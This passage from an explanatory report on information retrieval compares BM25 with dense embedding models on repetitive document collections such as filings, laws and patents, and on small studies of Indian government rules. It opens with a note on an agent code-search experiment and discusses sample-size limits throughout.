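In a last experiment, agents used grep, a lexical index or a dense index on 96 tasks, and a task counted as solved when the agent edited exactly the right files. Success rates with the three tools were within about 4 percentage points of each other. The standard error of a 20 per cent success rate on 96 tasks is about 4 points, so the experiment could not have detected a modest advantage for any of the tools. Changing the language model made a much larger difference.

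### Repetitive documents

Company filings, laws and patents repeat the same phrases, so dense models encode many passages similarly. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) introduces RedQA, a test built from such documents, with a Wikipedia set for comparison. A language model wrote questions that each require one to four separate facts, and any passage containing a required fact counts as correct. Scores are the percentage of required facts found in the first ten results.

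| Collection | BM25 | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 64.6 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Company filings | 59.9 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| US laws | 49.1 | 61.2 | 67.2 |
| Patents | 76.4 | 82.0 | 84.1 |

The dense models beat BM25 on every collection, but the OpenAI model's lead shrank from 28 points on Wikipedia to 8 on company filings and 6 on patents. BM25 scored higher on patents than on Wikipedia, and its scores on filings and laws fell much less than the dense models' scores did. Cho and Lee found that Qwen3-Embedding-8B did worst on the laws, where passages were most similar to each other, rather than on the filings, where the most facts were repeated. Repeating a fact gives a retriever more chances to find it, but a retriever can easily confuse similar passages that contain different facts.

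These four collections are small, with 3,000 to 4,000 passages each, and they differ in vocabulary as well as repetition. The test therefore supports the idea that similar passages reduce dense retrievers' advantage, but it cannot separate that effect from the effects of other differences between the fields.

### Small samples and other languages

Singh (2026), in *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared untuned BM25 with five small dense models on four Indian government documents, using 200 questions on each. BM25 did better on the leave rules and conduct rules for civil servants, and the dense models did better on a large compilation of service rules and on the Right to Information Act. Some gaps were large. In one setting on the conduct rules, BM25 found 92 per cent of the evidence in its top ten results, against 71 per cent for the dense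 model MPNet. In another setting on the Right to Information Act, the dense model E5 found 96 per cent and BM25 found 87 per cent.

Averaged over all four documents, the best dense setup found 95.8 per cent of the evidence and the best BM25 setup found 91.8 per cent. Each method won on two documents, so the winner can change from document to document even within one government's rules. Four documents are far too few to show how often BM25 wins on legal text, and Singh tested none of the large embedding models that lead current benchmarks. A language model also wrote the questions from the documents, which can favour BM25.

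Nearly all these tests are in English. Tateno's HAKARI-Bench covers many more languages, but BM25's overall rank on it comes from an average that includes English tasks, so that rank can't show whether BM25 does better or worse in other languages.
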